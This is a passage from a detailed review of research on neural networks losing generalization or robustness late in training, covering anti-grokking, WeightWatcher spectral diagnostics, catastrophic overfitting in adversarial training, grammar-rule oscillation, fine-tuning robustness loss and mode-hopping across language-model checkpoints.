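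Prakash and Martin (2026) describe a third experiment in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, a paper from May that they revised in December. An eight-layer network modelled on GPT-2 learned invented facts and had to combine them in pairs, much as one might work out who employs Anna's mother by knowing who her mother is and who employs that person. This network too learned to generalize and then lost a substantial part of that ability.

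The training curve doesn't show these collapses, but an ordinary validation set would reveal all of them. A set of 100 labelled images would be enough, since at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best validation score would pick one from around the millionth step and avoid the collapse.

The main digits runs used no weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 prevented most of the drop in test accuracy, which dipped a little after its peak and then stayed close to that peak for a long time. A small amount is not always enough, since the GPT-2-style network lost accuracy despite a weight decay of 0.001.

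### From a layer's weights to a diagnosis

Prakash and Martin also claim that the collapse can be detected from the weights alone. This would help someone who downloads a model without its training history and has no labelled examples. They use WeightWatcher, an open-source program made by Martin's consultancy, Calculation Consulting, so Martin has an interest in the program's success.

The weights of a layer form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. WeightWatcher calculates

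X = WᵀW / N

and finds the eigenvalues of X. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer responds along one direction, and together they make up the layer's spectrum. If the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ², the spectrum of a large layer would follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which lies between

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

The first layer of the digits network connects 784 pixels to 200 units. With σ² = 1, random weights would give eigenvalues between about 0.24 and 2.27.

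Training usually produces some much larger eigenvalues. The density of eigenvalues λ in the upper tail of the spectrum often falls roughly as a power law, λ^(−α). Doubling λ divides the density by 16 if α is 4, but only by 4 if α is 2, so a lower α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. According to heavy-tailed self-regularization, the theory behind WeightWatcher, layers generalize best when α is about 2, are close to random when it is above 5 or 6, and have overfitted when it is below 2.

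WeightWatcher's other test shuffles all the weights in a layer and fits a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the shuffled layer's spectrum. It then counts the eigenvalues that lie further above the curve's upper edge than random fluctuation would explain. Prakash and Martin call these outliers correlation traps. In the digits network's second layer, which is 200 by 200, the upper edge is at about 4. Shortly before the collapse, the shuffled layer had an eigenvalue of about 6.3.

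### How well alpha tracks the collapse

For the digits, Prakash and Martin measured α near the end of each phase, after about 100,000, one million and ten million steps. For modular addition, they reported α averaged over the network's eight weight matrices.

| Layer | Before generalizing | Best test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Digits, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
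| Digits, average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition, average | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

On the digits, α clearly separates the phases, but test accuracy was best when α averaged 2.9, not the theory's ideal value of 2. The average reached 2 only later, when accuracy was already falling, so a developer who waited for 2 would have stopped training too late. Prakash and Martin suggest that the small dataset slowed the layers' progress towards 2, and that traps had formed by the time they got there. Their first report called a fall below 2 an early warning, but the February paper places that fall just after the main drop in accuracy.

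On modular addition, the average α matches the theory almost exactly when test accuracy peaks, but returns to nearly its original value after the collapse. An α of about 4 could therefore mean that the network has not yet generalized or that it has generalized and then collapsed. Prakash and Martin consider the late values unreliable because traps interfere with the power-law fit.

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that estimates of how heavy the tail is also depend on the shape of the matrix, so α can differ between a wide layer and a square one for reasons unrelated to training. They correct for this by taking the spectra of smaller pieces of each matrix that all have the same proportions. This bias could explain part of the difference between the two digits layers, but not the change in either layer over time,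 because a layer's shape stays the same during training.

Prakash and Martin have changed their view of α. In June 2025 they wrote that it distinguishes all three phases by itself. By February 2026 they were treating it as a secondary signal, and the December revision relies on traps and no longer includes a table of α.

They also compared α with four older measures on the digits:

- Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, kept rising through the collapse, as it had before.
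- Absolute weight entropy depends on the sizes of the weights. A sharp fall is supposed to indicate generalization, but it also fell sharply during the collapse.
- Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when a tenth of the weights are set to zero, stayed low.
- The overall size of the weights, called the weight norm, kept growing in the main runs, through good and bad phases alike.

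Prakash and Martin's conclusion that these measures miss the collapse is too strong for the weight norm. In the run with initial weights multiplied by four, the norm averaged 17.5 before the network generalized, 16.8 afterwards and 27.6 during the collapse. Someone with the whole training history would have seen this rise, although a norm of 27.6 at a single checkpoint can't be interpreted without knowing what is normal for that network.

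### What the traps are, and whether they do harm

Traps mark the collapse more consistently than α does. On the digits, Prakash and Martin found no traps in the first two layers before generalization. After the collapse, they found an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. With weight decay, the first layer had only two. In modular addition, the eight matrices went from no traps to an average of about five each.

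A trap is not a reliable warning of collapse, however. The table in the 2025 report listed one in each of the two digits layers at peak accuracy, although the text said there were none. The December revision's main table lists none at that point, but another table in the revision gives 2.3 on average across all three layers during the good phase and 34 during the collapse. The increase is large in every version, but a user with a single checkpoint would have to choose a threshold.

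The collapsed network differs from a random one. In the December revision, Prakash and Martin compared its shuffled first layer with 1,000 random matrices of the same size, and the layer deviated further from the Marchenko–Pastur curve than any of them. The layers from the earlier phases showed no unusual deviation.

Shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but not their values, so an outlier that persists through many shuffles must come from the values. Correlation traps therefore don't measure how the weights are arranged, despite their name. A single very large weight is enough to cause one, as proved in the February paper. In the first layer of the digits network, that weight would have to be about 42 times the standard deviation of the weights. The weights in that layer started between −0.29 and 0.29, and after the collapse one of them was about −14.8.

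Prakash and Martin argue that traps involve more than a few extreme weights. They set the largest weights to zero, as many as there were traps, and the number of traps fell from 38 to 23. Most traps remained, as they say, but changing about 40 of the network's 199,000 weights removed 40% of them. Kurtosis, a standard statistic for extreme values, also tracked the collapse in the GPT-2-style network, but not in modular addition.

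Their latest paper acknowledges that some traps are harmless and some even useful. Its example is a regression model whose inputs vary more along one direction than the others, and that direction helps predict the answer. Let γ be the strength of the extra variation and c the number of features per training example. The extra variation produces a detectable outlier if γ is greater than √c, but it increases the test error only if γ is less than c(c − 2). With four features per example, a detectable outlier is harmful when γ is between 2 and 8 and helpful when γ is above 8, so detecting an outlier isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful or helpful.

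Prakash and Martin therefore added a test that uses random inputs. They remove one trap, undo the shuffling, and compare the outputs of the edited network with those of the original. If p and q are the two sets of output probabilities for an input and m is their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero when removing the trap changes nothing. Across the traps they examined, it had rank correlations of between 0.71 and 0.90 with the change in test error.

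But the formula gives the same result if p and q are swapped, so a trap whose removal corrects wrong answers can get the same score as one whose removal makes right answers wrong. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that only labelled examples can show whether a trap helps or hurts. Without data, their method can identify which parts of a network to investigate, but it cannot establish that the network has lost accuracy.

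They did show that removing traps can help. They took a collapsed digits network with 50.3% test accuracy and trained it for another 3,000 passes through the images. Ordinary training left accuracy at 50.8%, repeatedly editing the largest weights raised it to 58.9%, and repeatedly removing the traps raised it to 64.5%. Traps therefore seem to cause part of the damage, although editing the largest weights produced more than half as much improvement as removing the traps. Even the best result was far below the 89% that the similar network in the first table averaged before its collapse.

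After the collapse, the network classified random noise as "5" almost every time. The direction its first layer responded to most strongly had also come to look like a handwritten digit. Prakash and Martin think the network had memorized particular training images, but they caution that these observations don't establish the cause of the collapse.

### Other ways to lose generalization

A network can also lose its ability to generalize when it continues training on less data, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call ungrokking. Their paper, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explains grokking as a competition inside the network between memorizing the examples and applying a general rule. Weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a rule needs the same weights however many examples it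 covers. As the amount of training data increases, there should therefore be a critical point where weight decay switches from favouring memorizing to favouring the rule.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained small transformers on the full table of 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. They estimated the critical size at somewhat less than 1,500 sums. The strength of the weight decay barely affected the final accuracy.

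Ungrokking requires a change in the training data, whereas anti-grokking occurs with the data unchanged. Varma and colleagues' theory also depends on weight decay, but the severe collapse on the digits happened without it. They acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because grokking too can happen without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical model, that delayed generalization can happen without it.

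Anti-grokking might instead come partly from the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Thilak and Littwin (2022) reported in *The Slingshot Mechanism* that very late in training with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, stable and unstable periods can alternate repeatedly. The digits runs used an adaptive optimizer, AdamW, for millions of steps without weight decay, so such instability might be expected. Prakash and Martin varied the initial weights and the weight decay but did not compare AdamW with a non-adaptive optimizer.

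Nobody else appears to have reproduced the collapse as of December 2026. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses it, but its experiments stop at 50,000 steps, long before the digits network reached its peak. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses "anti-grokking" differently, for a way of dividing the data that prevents grokking. Prakash and Martin's own evidence is strongest for the digits, where their curves average ten runs, compared with two runs for each of the other two tasks.

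### How much weights alone can reveal

Martin, Peng and Mahoney had already judged networks by their weights in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020). They compared published networks using a weighted average of α that counts layers with larger top eigenvalues more heavily. This average worked well for well-trained image and language models but could behave oddly for poorly trained ones, which are the models a user would most want to identify.

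The theory behind such measures is still weak. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, write that they "lack a rigorous statistical justification", and one of the co-authors is Michael Mahoney, who helped to develop the theory. They derive an alternative from Bayesian statistics that uses only the last layer. With its one adjustable setting at the best value, it equals

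½ log(A/G) + constant

where A is the ordinary average of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. It tracked test accuracy across image classifiers trained on ImageNet and across two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, and it justifies comparisons only between models trained on the same data.

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, provide some outside evidence that weights contain information about memorization. They trained small networks on images and tabular data, then measured how easily an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training set. A WeightWatcher measure called stable rank, roughly the number of directions a layer uses, predicted the attacker's overall success better than the gap between training and test accuracy did.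 However, they did not try to estimate accuracy on new data.

A more basic limitation of all these measures is that they cannot detect a distribution shift at hospital B. The tumour classifier has the same weights at both hospitals, so any score calculated from the weights alone is the same at both, even if accuracy is 80% at one and 60% at the other. Such a score might still help to detect overfitting or to rank several networks.

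### Traps in large language models

Prakash and Martin also ran WeightWatcher on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published. In February they reported that unusually many layers had an α below 2, and suggested that this might hurt the models' performance in unpredictable ways. In the later paper they counted traps in each layer and found many, but described the results as "screening evidence only".

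The later description is right, because they measured no loss of accuracy in either model, removed no traps and did not run their random-input test. These traps could be harmful, harmless or useful. The values of α are also hard to interpret, because the matrices in a language model have different shapes, which can bias the estimates as Hu and colleagues describe. There is also little reason to expect the same kind of collapse, because the digits network had seen each image two million times by the end of its training, far more often than a large language model sees most of its training text. Since the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power could remove the traps and measure the effect on labelled tasks.

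## Controlled training runs in which the validation curve misses the loss

An ordinary validation set would have revealed anti-grokking, the late collapse in Prakash and Martin's digits network. In other experiments, held-out accuracy stayed level or rose while the network lost an ability that the validation set did not test. This happened in networks trained to withstand attacks, small language models learning a grammar rule, and pretrained networks during fine-tuning.

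### Attacks with one step and with many

In most of the experiments below, an attack may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. The single-step attack then changes every pixel by the full 8 levels at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x), with ε = 8

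The gradient is a reliable guide to the loss only near the original image. A multi-step attack therefore takes a smaller step, such as 2 levels, recalculates the gradient at the new image and repeats. It pulls back any pixel that has moved more than 8 levels from its original value. Training on an attack with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

A network can learn to withstand the single-step attack without becoming robust. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, point out that this attack moves pixels by the full 8 levels or not at all. The network may learn to answer correctly only at those values and still be fooled when pixels move by 3 or 4 levels. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* confirmed that, after the failure, a small step in the attack's direction fools the network more often than the full step.

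### Robustness lost within one epoch

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 50-step attack from ten random starting points. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, 50-step attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Single-step attack, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
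| Random start, then one step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, then one step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step attack | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The training method with the highest accuracy on unaltered images produced networks with no robustness. Starting the attack from a random point within the limit helped because the network was then also trained on pixel changes smaller than the limit. A step of 16 levels removed that benefit because it pushes every pixel to the limit from any starting point.

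In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, accuracy under a ten-step attack suddenly collapsed around epoch 13 of a 200-epoch run, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped. The same failure occurred with a different single-step attack, but in that case the attack's changes became too small to fool the network.

Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the main drop took 75 batches. Of the images on which the network had withstood the attack, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The earliest tended to be images that the network had classified correctly by a small margin.

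The curves mislead here because the test conditions are too easy. Wong and colleagues check for the problem by running a five-step attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch, which takes very little computing time. Stopping training when this check detected the problem yielded a network with 38.9% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 14 percentage points lower than after full training.

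Pan's remedy lets training continue, but resets the network to a running average of its weights when validation accuracy under a ten-step attack falls more than 8 points below its best. In one run this worked, and the final network correctly classified 50.6% of test images under a strong set of attacks. With a 10-point threshold, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.9%.

Even a ten-step attack can be too weak to reveal a loss of robustness. In another of Pan's runs, validation accuracy under that attack stayed high even though robustness on the test images had collapsed. Pan knows of no validation measure that would have revealed the collapse.

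### What a check once per epoch can miss

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) compared two 30-epoch runs that used random starts. When checked once per epoch, the first run seemed to keep its robustness and the second seemed to lose it around epoch 26. They then tested both networks every ten batches during the last five epochs and found that both had collapsed, but the first had recovered within a few batches.

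An epoch of CIFAR-10 contains about 390 batches of 128 images. If a network loses its robustness for ten batches at a random moment, checking once per epoch has about a 3% chance of detecting the loss, and checking every 20 batches has a 50% chance. A brief loss can matter even if the network would recover, because training could end during one. The final network would then have no robustness, and the earlier once-per-epoch checks would have given no warning.

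Recovery also becomes less reliable in long runs. Li, Jana and colleagues started 25 runs with different seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and every one collapsed before epoch 70. They then checked accuracy under attack on a random batch of validation images every 20 batches, and switched temporarily to a multi-step attack whenever it fell by more than 10 points. The final networks correctly classified 48.4% of attacked images, compared with 46.1% for the 30-epoch method and 51.7% for multi-step training throughout. Training took 28 minutes, compared with 12 for the 30-epoch method and 166 for multi-step training. The researchers attribute the extra time over the 30-epoch method to the larger number of epochs.

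Frequent checks on few images are noisy. If each validation batch has 128 images and accuracy under attack is 45%, the difference between two checks has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a drop of more than 10 points would occur by chance in about one check in twenty. This matters little if a false alarm causes only 20 batches of slower training, but a developer who stops training at the first alarm would need more images or a higher threshold.

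Measuring more often can also give some warning of a collapse. Pan measured the cosine of the angle between the directions of the training attack and a multi-step attack. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. None of the statistics that Pan calculated once per epoch gave a consistent warning.

Catastrophic overfitting is common in single-step training. Besides the 25 collapses on the long schedule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's method collapsed without the resets. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more prevalent in single-step than in other adversarial training, so it may also occur in multi-step training.

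Multi-step training more often causes a gradual decline, which researchers call robust overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) saw test accuracy under attack peak at 47.8% and end at 42.5%, while accuracy under attack on the training images kept rising. The decline was much smaller when the attack could change pixels by only 2 levels. Checking validation accuracy under the multi-step attack once per epoch is enough to show robust overfitting.

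### Competing explanations of the collapse

Wei and colleagues explain both the sudden and the gradual loss by pointing to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise the truck's score for "car". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, even though wheels help it classify new images under attack.

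To measure this, the researchers calculated how much each internal feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images. They compared each class's contributions with every other class's by cosine similarity and added up the positive values. With ten classes, the total is at most 90. In multi-step training, it was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end. After catastrophic overfitting in a single-step run, it was 2.1.

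The correlation is clear, but the collapse could have caused the loss of shared features. Pan found that the training attack has almost no effect on a collapsed network, which therefore trains on effectively unaltered images. Wei and colleagues' own tests show that networks trained on unaltered images also make little use of shared features.

Pan's explanation is that training does almost nothing to push the weights back once they drift. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under the ten-step attack. This doesn't explain what starts the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the content of the image. These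 explanations could all be partly right, but testing with a stronger attack is still necessary.

### A grammar rule that comes and goes

A language model can also switch between two rules that give the same answers on the validation set. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model has to move "does" to the front. It could do this with either a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or the correct rule of English, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause.

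The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question begins with "Does my unicorn", while the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question. Every question in the training and validation sets fitted both rules, so a model could score 100% on those sets with either rule. On sentences that separate the rules, the correct rule scores 100% and the linear rule scores 0%.

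Qin and colleagues trained 50 models with different seeds on each version of the data. Training loss and held-out accuracy were stable and nearly identical across seeds. On the separating sentences, some runs settled and others swung up and down until the end of training. To measure the swings, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation, which is the average change in accuracy between successive checkpoints:

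TV = (1/|T|) Σ |acc_t − acc_(t−1)|

Here acc_t is accuracy on the separating sentences at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. If accuracy alternates between 20% and 80% from one checkpoint to the next, the total variation is 60 points. A single lasting jump from 0% to 100% in a run of 150 checkpoints adds less than 1 point. The measure also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If only every second checkpoint of the alternating run were kept, accuracy would be 20% each time and the total variation would be zero.

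The training data strongly affected whether a run settled on one rule. Besides forming questions, the models had to copy statements. Statements with a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing", pushed models toward the correct rule, while statements with the clause at the end pushed them toward the linear one. When most statements were of one kind, most runs settled on the corresponding rule. With a more even mix, more runs were unstable. Across these mixes, every stable run ended at either 100% or 0% on the separating sentences.

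The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the copied statements all had a clause in the middle and used fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models had only memorized how to handle similar structures. With about 5 to 20 structures, accuracy oscillated. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the correct rule.

This validation curve misleads because the validation sentences come from the source distribution, where the two rules never conflict. The training procedure is underspecified, since different seeds lead to different rules, and in unstable runs the result also depends on when training stops. Testing every checkpoint on a few dozen sentences where the rules disagree would have exposed the large swings. A program can generate and label these sentences, so the main difficulty is knowing which two rules to distinguish.

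Unlabelled separating sentences would also help, because a model that switches rules changes its answers on them between checkpoints. But they would not help detect a model that has settled on the wrong rule, because its answers would stay the same.

Nobody knows how common such oscillation is in ordinary training. These models had a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models. But OLMo3-32B briefly failed on simple sums, which shows that accuracy can also swing sharply in a large model.

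### Robustness lost during fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a network can lose its advantage over other models while its accuracy on new data keeps rising. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied this with effective robustness, a model's distance above the accuracy line of other models:

effective robustness = target accuracy − target accuracy predicted by the line

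Their line predicts 62.8% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, and 75.2% for one with 85%. Suppose that midway through fine-tuning, a network reaches 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNet-V2, about 3 points above the line. If it finishes at 85% and 75.2%, its ImageNet-V2 accuracy has risen by about 9 points, but its effective robustness has fallen from about 3 points to zero.

Andreassen and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then gradually disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. This happened with every pretrained architecture they tried, whereas networks trained from scratch never showed significant effective robustness. Larger networks and more varied pretraining data gave higher peaks. However, a large network that had lost its effective robustness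 on ImageNet-V2 still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, two other collections of shifted images.

At its peak, the best of these networks also correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet test images that every ordinary comparison model got wrong, or about 10% of them. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of right and wrong answers had become much like that of the comparison models.

The researchers tried to preserve the advantage by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. In one network, this kept accuracy on the original task at 63% instead of 39%, but did not preserve effective robustness. Keeping the original classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either. They note that later work on networks like CLIP had more success by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

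Here too, the validation images come from the source distribution, but the curve still identifies the right checkpoint if the aim is the highest target accuracy. It does not show that the network's advantage is disappearing. Detecting that requires labelled target images and a line fitted to other models' results. With target accuracy near 65%, about 1,000 labels give a margin of error of 3 points, roughly the size of the advantage in the example. The same images can be used for every checkpoint. Results for many models on ImageNet-V2 are already public, but hospital B would have to produce its own.

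Resistance to attacks can fall during fine-tuning. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 231 image models in seven ways, without adversarial training. They tested the models with a 15-step attack that could change each pixel by only one intensity level. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, four of the methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400 and then declined to about 10%. It rose and then fell with every method, but the fall was gentler on CIFAR-10.

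Accuracy on pictures in other styles, such as sketches, departed from this pattern by levelling off below ordinary accuracy and then moving with it. This fits the results on ImageNet-V2, where target accuracy rose even as effective robustness disappeared. Accuracy under attack and accuracy on other image styles therefore need separate tests.

For attacks, the validation conditions are again too easy. Running the attack on labelled images would reveal the decline, but takes 15 gradient calculations per image. The timing of the checks matters even though the decline is gradual, because a developer who checks too rarely could miss the peak and think the network's accuracy under attack had always been low. Fine-tuning often converges within a few epochs, so Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues considered one check per epoch too coarse and tested every 50 steps for the first 700.

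## Released language-model checkpoints and the choice of a checkpoint

Large language models can also lose an ability briefly during training, as OLMo3-32B did on simple sums between two good checkpoints. Wen and colleagues, who call such sudden changes mode-hopping, found this while testing public checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very broad collection. They tested two families of open models, OLMo3 (with 7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (with 8 and 70 billion). The developers have released hundreds of checkpoints for OLMo3 and more than 40 for Apertus.

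### Tests with a tempting wrong answer

In the test with the sums, the prompt contains 32 solved examples whose answers form a sequence, which can lead the model to continue the sequence instead of solving the next sum. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer and to the next number in the sequence. The drop to 0%, between scores of 81% and 81.7%, was measured on 494 such questions.

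Sampling error can't explain this, since the 95% margin of error at a score of 81% is about 3.5 points. But following the sequence gives a wrong answer on all 494 questions, so a single change in how strongly the model follows sequences can make every answer wrong. A score of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the model had forgotten how to subtract.

Five other tests can mislead the models in different ways. In one, the examples label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", and the model must use the reversed labels. Another gives about 90 facts about a historical figure without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That test has only five questions per person, each asked 200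 times.

Wen and colleagues call the tests "toy". The tests take little compute and show which of two rules a model follows, but they don't measure how often the same swings would affect an ordinary user.

### Other explanations for the swings

The swings are not confined to early training, since the models had processed between 9 and 90 times as much text as a common rule recommends for their size. Noise in the checkpoints alone does not explain the swings either, because accuracy on the ten common datasets stayed stable. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) did measure fluctuations in scores on ordinary tests, however, and found that larger models were not reliably more stable.

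The choice of metric could also exaggerate a small change. On a question with two possible answers, if the probability of the correct answer falls from 51% to 49%, accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong answer, and the swings remained.

A model might have learned the answer but fail to write it in the required format. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The biographical test can't be scored this way because it has no fixed wrong answers to compare.

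The optimizer was another possible cause, because large training steps can make a network's weights fluctuate. The researchers loaded a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B with its saved optimizer state and trained it for one more step on random documents. The answer probabilities barely changed, even with a very large step.

This test rules out a sudden jump in a single step, but not an instability that grows over many steps. Neighbouring checkpoints in the sums example were 20 billion tokens apart. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made tiny changes to the weights of a small language model and continued training for 200 steps. The relative difference between the altered and unaltered runs' updates reached 0.96 when the change was made at step 2,000, but only 0.04 when it was made at step 4,000. Differences in held-out loss stayed small, and the experiment did not test for mode-hopping,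 so it shows only that a one-step test is too short.

If the weights were oscillating around a good solution, averaging several checkpoints should give weights close to it. Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which reduced the swings on the sequence tests but did not remove them. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* also found that averaging made ordinary scores steadier.

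### Competition for limited capacity

Wen and colleagues propose that general rules compete with shortcuts for a model's limited capacity, and that the training data in each period determines which prevail. They have since become slightly more cautious. In a May 2026 blog post, they wrote that the data "decides" which side wins, while the abstract of their September paper says it "may decide".

Their best evidence is a small experiment. They continued training one checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on three selections of text. Its score on the sums kept fluctuating when the text was random. The model settled on the correct rule when trained on text chosen because it had favoured that rule in the original run, and on the shortcut when trained on text that had favoured the shortcut. The data therefore seem to matter, at least for this checkpoint and test.

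The experiment doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason. Wen and colleagues have not identified the competing circuits inside the model, and larger models still swing, though on harder tasks. The original training text was also in random order, so two neighbouring periods of 20 billion tokens should contain very similar material. For the explanation to work, the model must be so evenly balanced between the two rules that chance differences in the text can switch it from one to the other.

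The swings also differ between datasets, so it is misleading to describe the whole model as switching modes. With reversed labels, the correlation across checkpoints between accuracy on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and between reviews and topic labels it was close to zero. A checkpoint that does well on one dataset may therefore do poorly on another. Accuracy did rise and fall together on paraphrased versions of the same reviews.

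Nobody appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal as of December 2026. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* also supports the broader point that smooth averages can hide sudden changes. It reports that the loss on individual pieces of text rises and falls suddenly while the overall loss declines smoothly.

### Which checkpoint to train further

Developers usually train a pretrained model further, for example to follow instructions, so they need to know which checkpoint will be best after that training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to choose two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one that did consistently well (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion). After fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After more general fine-tuning, the first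 was more robust than the second (53% against 21%) to attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

The earlier checkpoint also beat the final one and several nearby checkpoints. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance may account for part of that difference. A comparison of two checkpoints chosen as extremes can't show how well the tests would rank a typical set.

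Other studies also show that the last pretraining checkpoint is not always the best one to build on. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two checkpoints of the small model OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. The one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that in robot control, after reinforcement learning, an earlier checkpoint succeeded more often than the final one. Among checkpoints with similar success rates on a single attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts was a better guide to how well they would learn.

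*No Second Run* (2026) likewise concludes that a pretrained model's scores don't fully show how much it will gain from later training. It also finds that the same benchmark can give very different scores depending on how the questions are presented to the model. Briefly running the planned fine-tuning on a few checkpoints is a more direct test than any of these scores.

Using one checkpoint to compare two training methods is risky for the same reason. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial sequences before pretraining improves a model's grammar. In one model with 500 million weights, this training appeared to raise the score by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint. On average over six checkpoints, it lowered the score by 0.28 points, with gains at only two of the six.

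### Held-out scores compared with an oracle

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing a checkpoint on validation data. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image collections, and recorded validation and test scores after every epoch. An oracle that could see the test labels would pick the epoch with the best test score. The gap is

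gap = (oracle's test score − chosen checkpoint's test score) / oracle's test score

so a checkpoint with 72% accuracy has a gap of 10% if the oracle's has 80%.

The researchers compared two ways to choose a checkpoint. In the first, the developer trains to the planned end and then chooses among all the checkpoints. In the second, called early stopping, the developer stops training once the validation measure has gone 20 epochs without improving and keeps the best checkpoint. The table gives the gap that only one run in twenty exceeded, for networks trained with the most common loss function. "Score" means the same measure that the test uses, and macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the classes.

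| Data and test measure | Full run, lowest loss | Full run, best score | Early stopping, loss | Early stopping, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |

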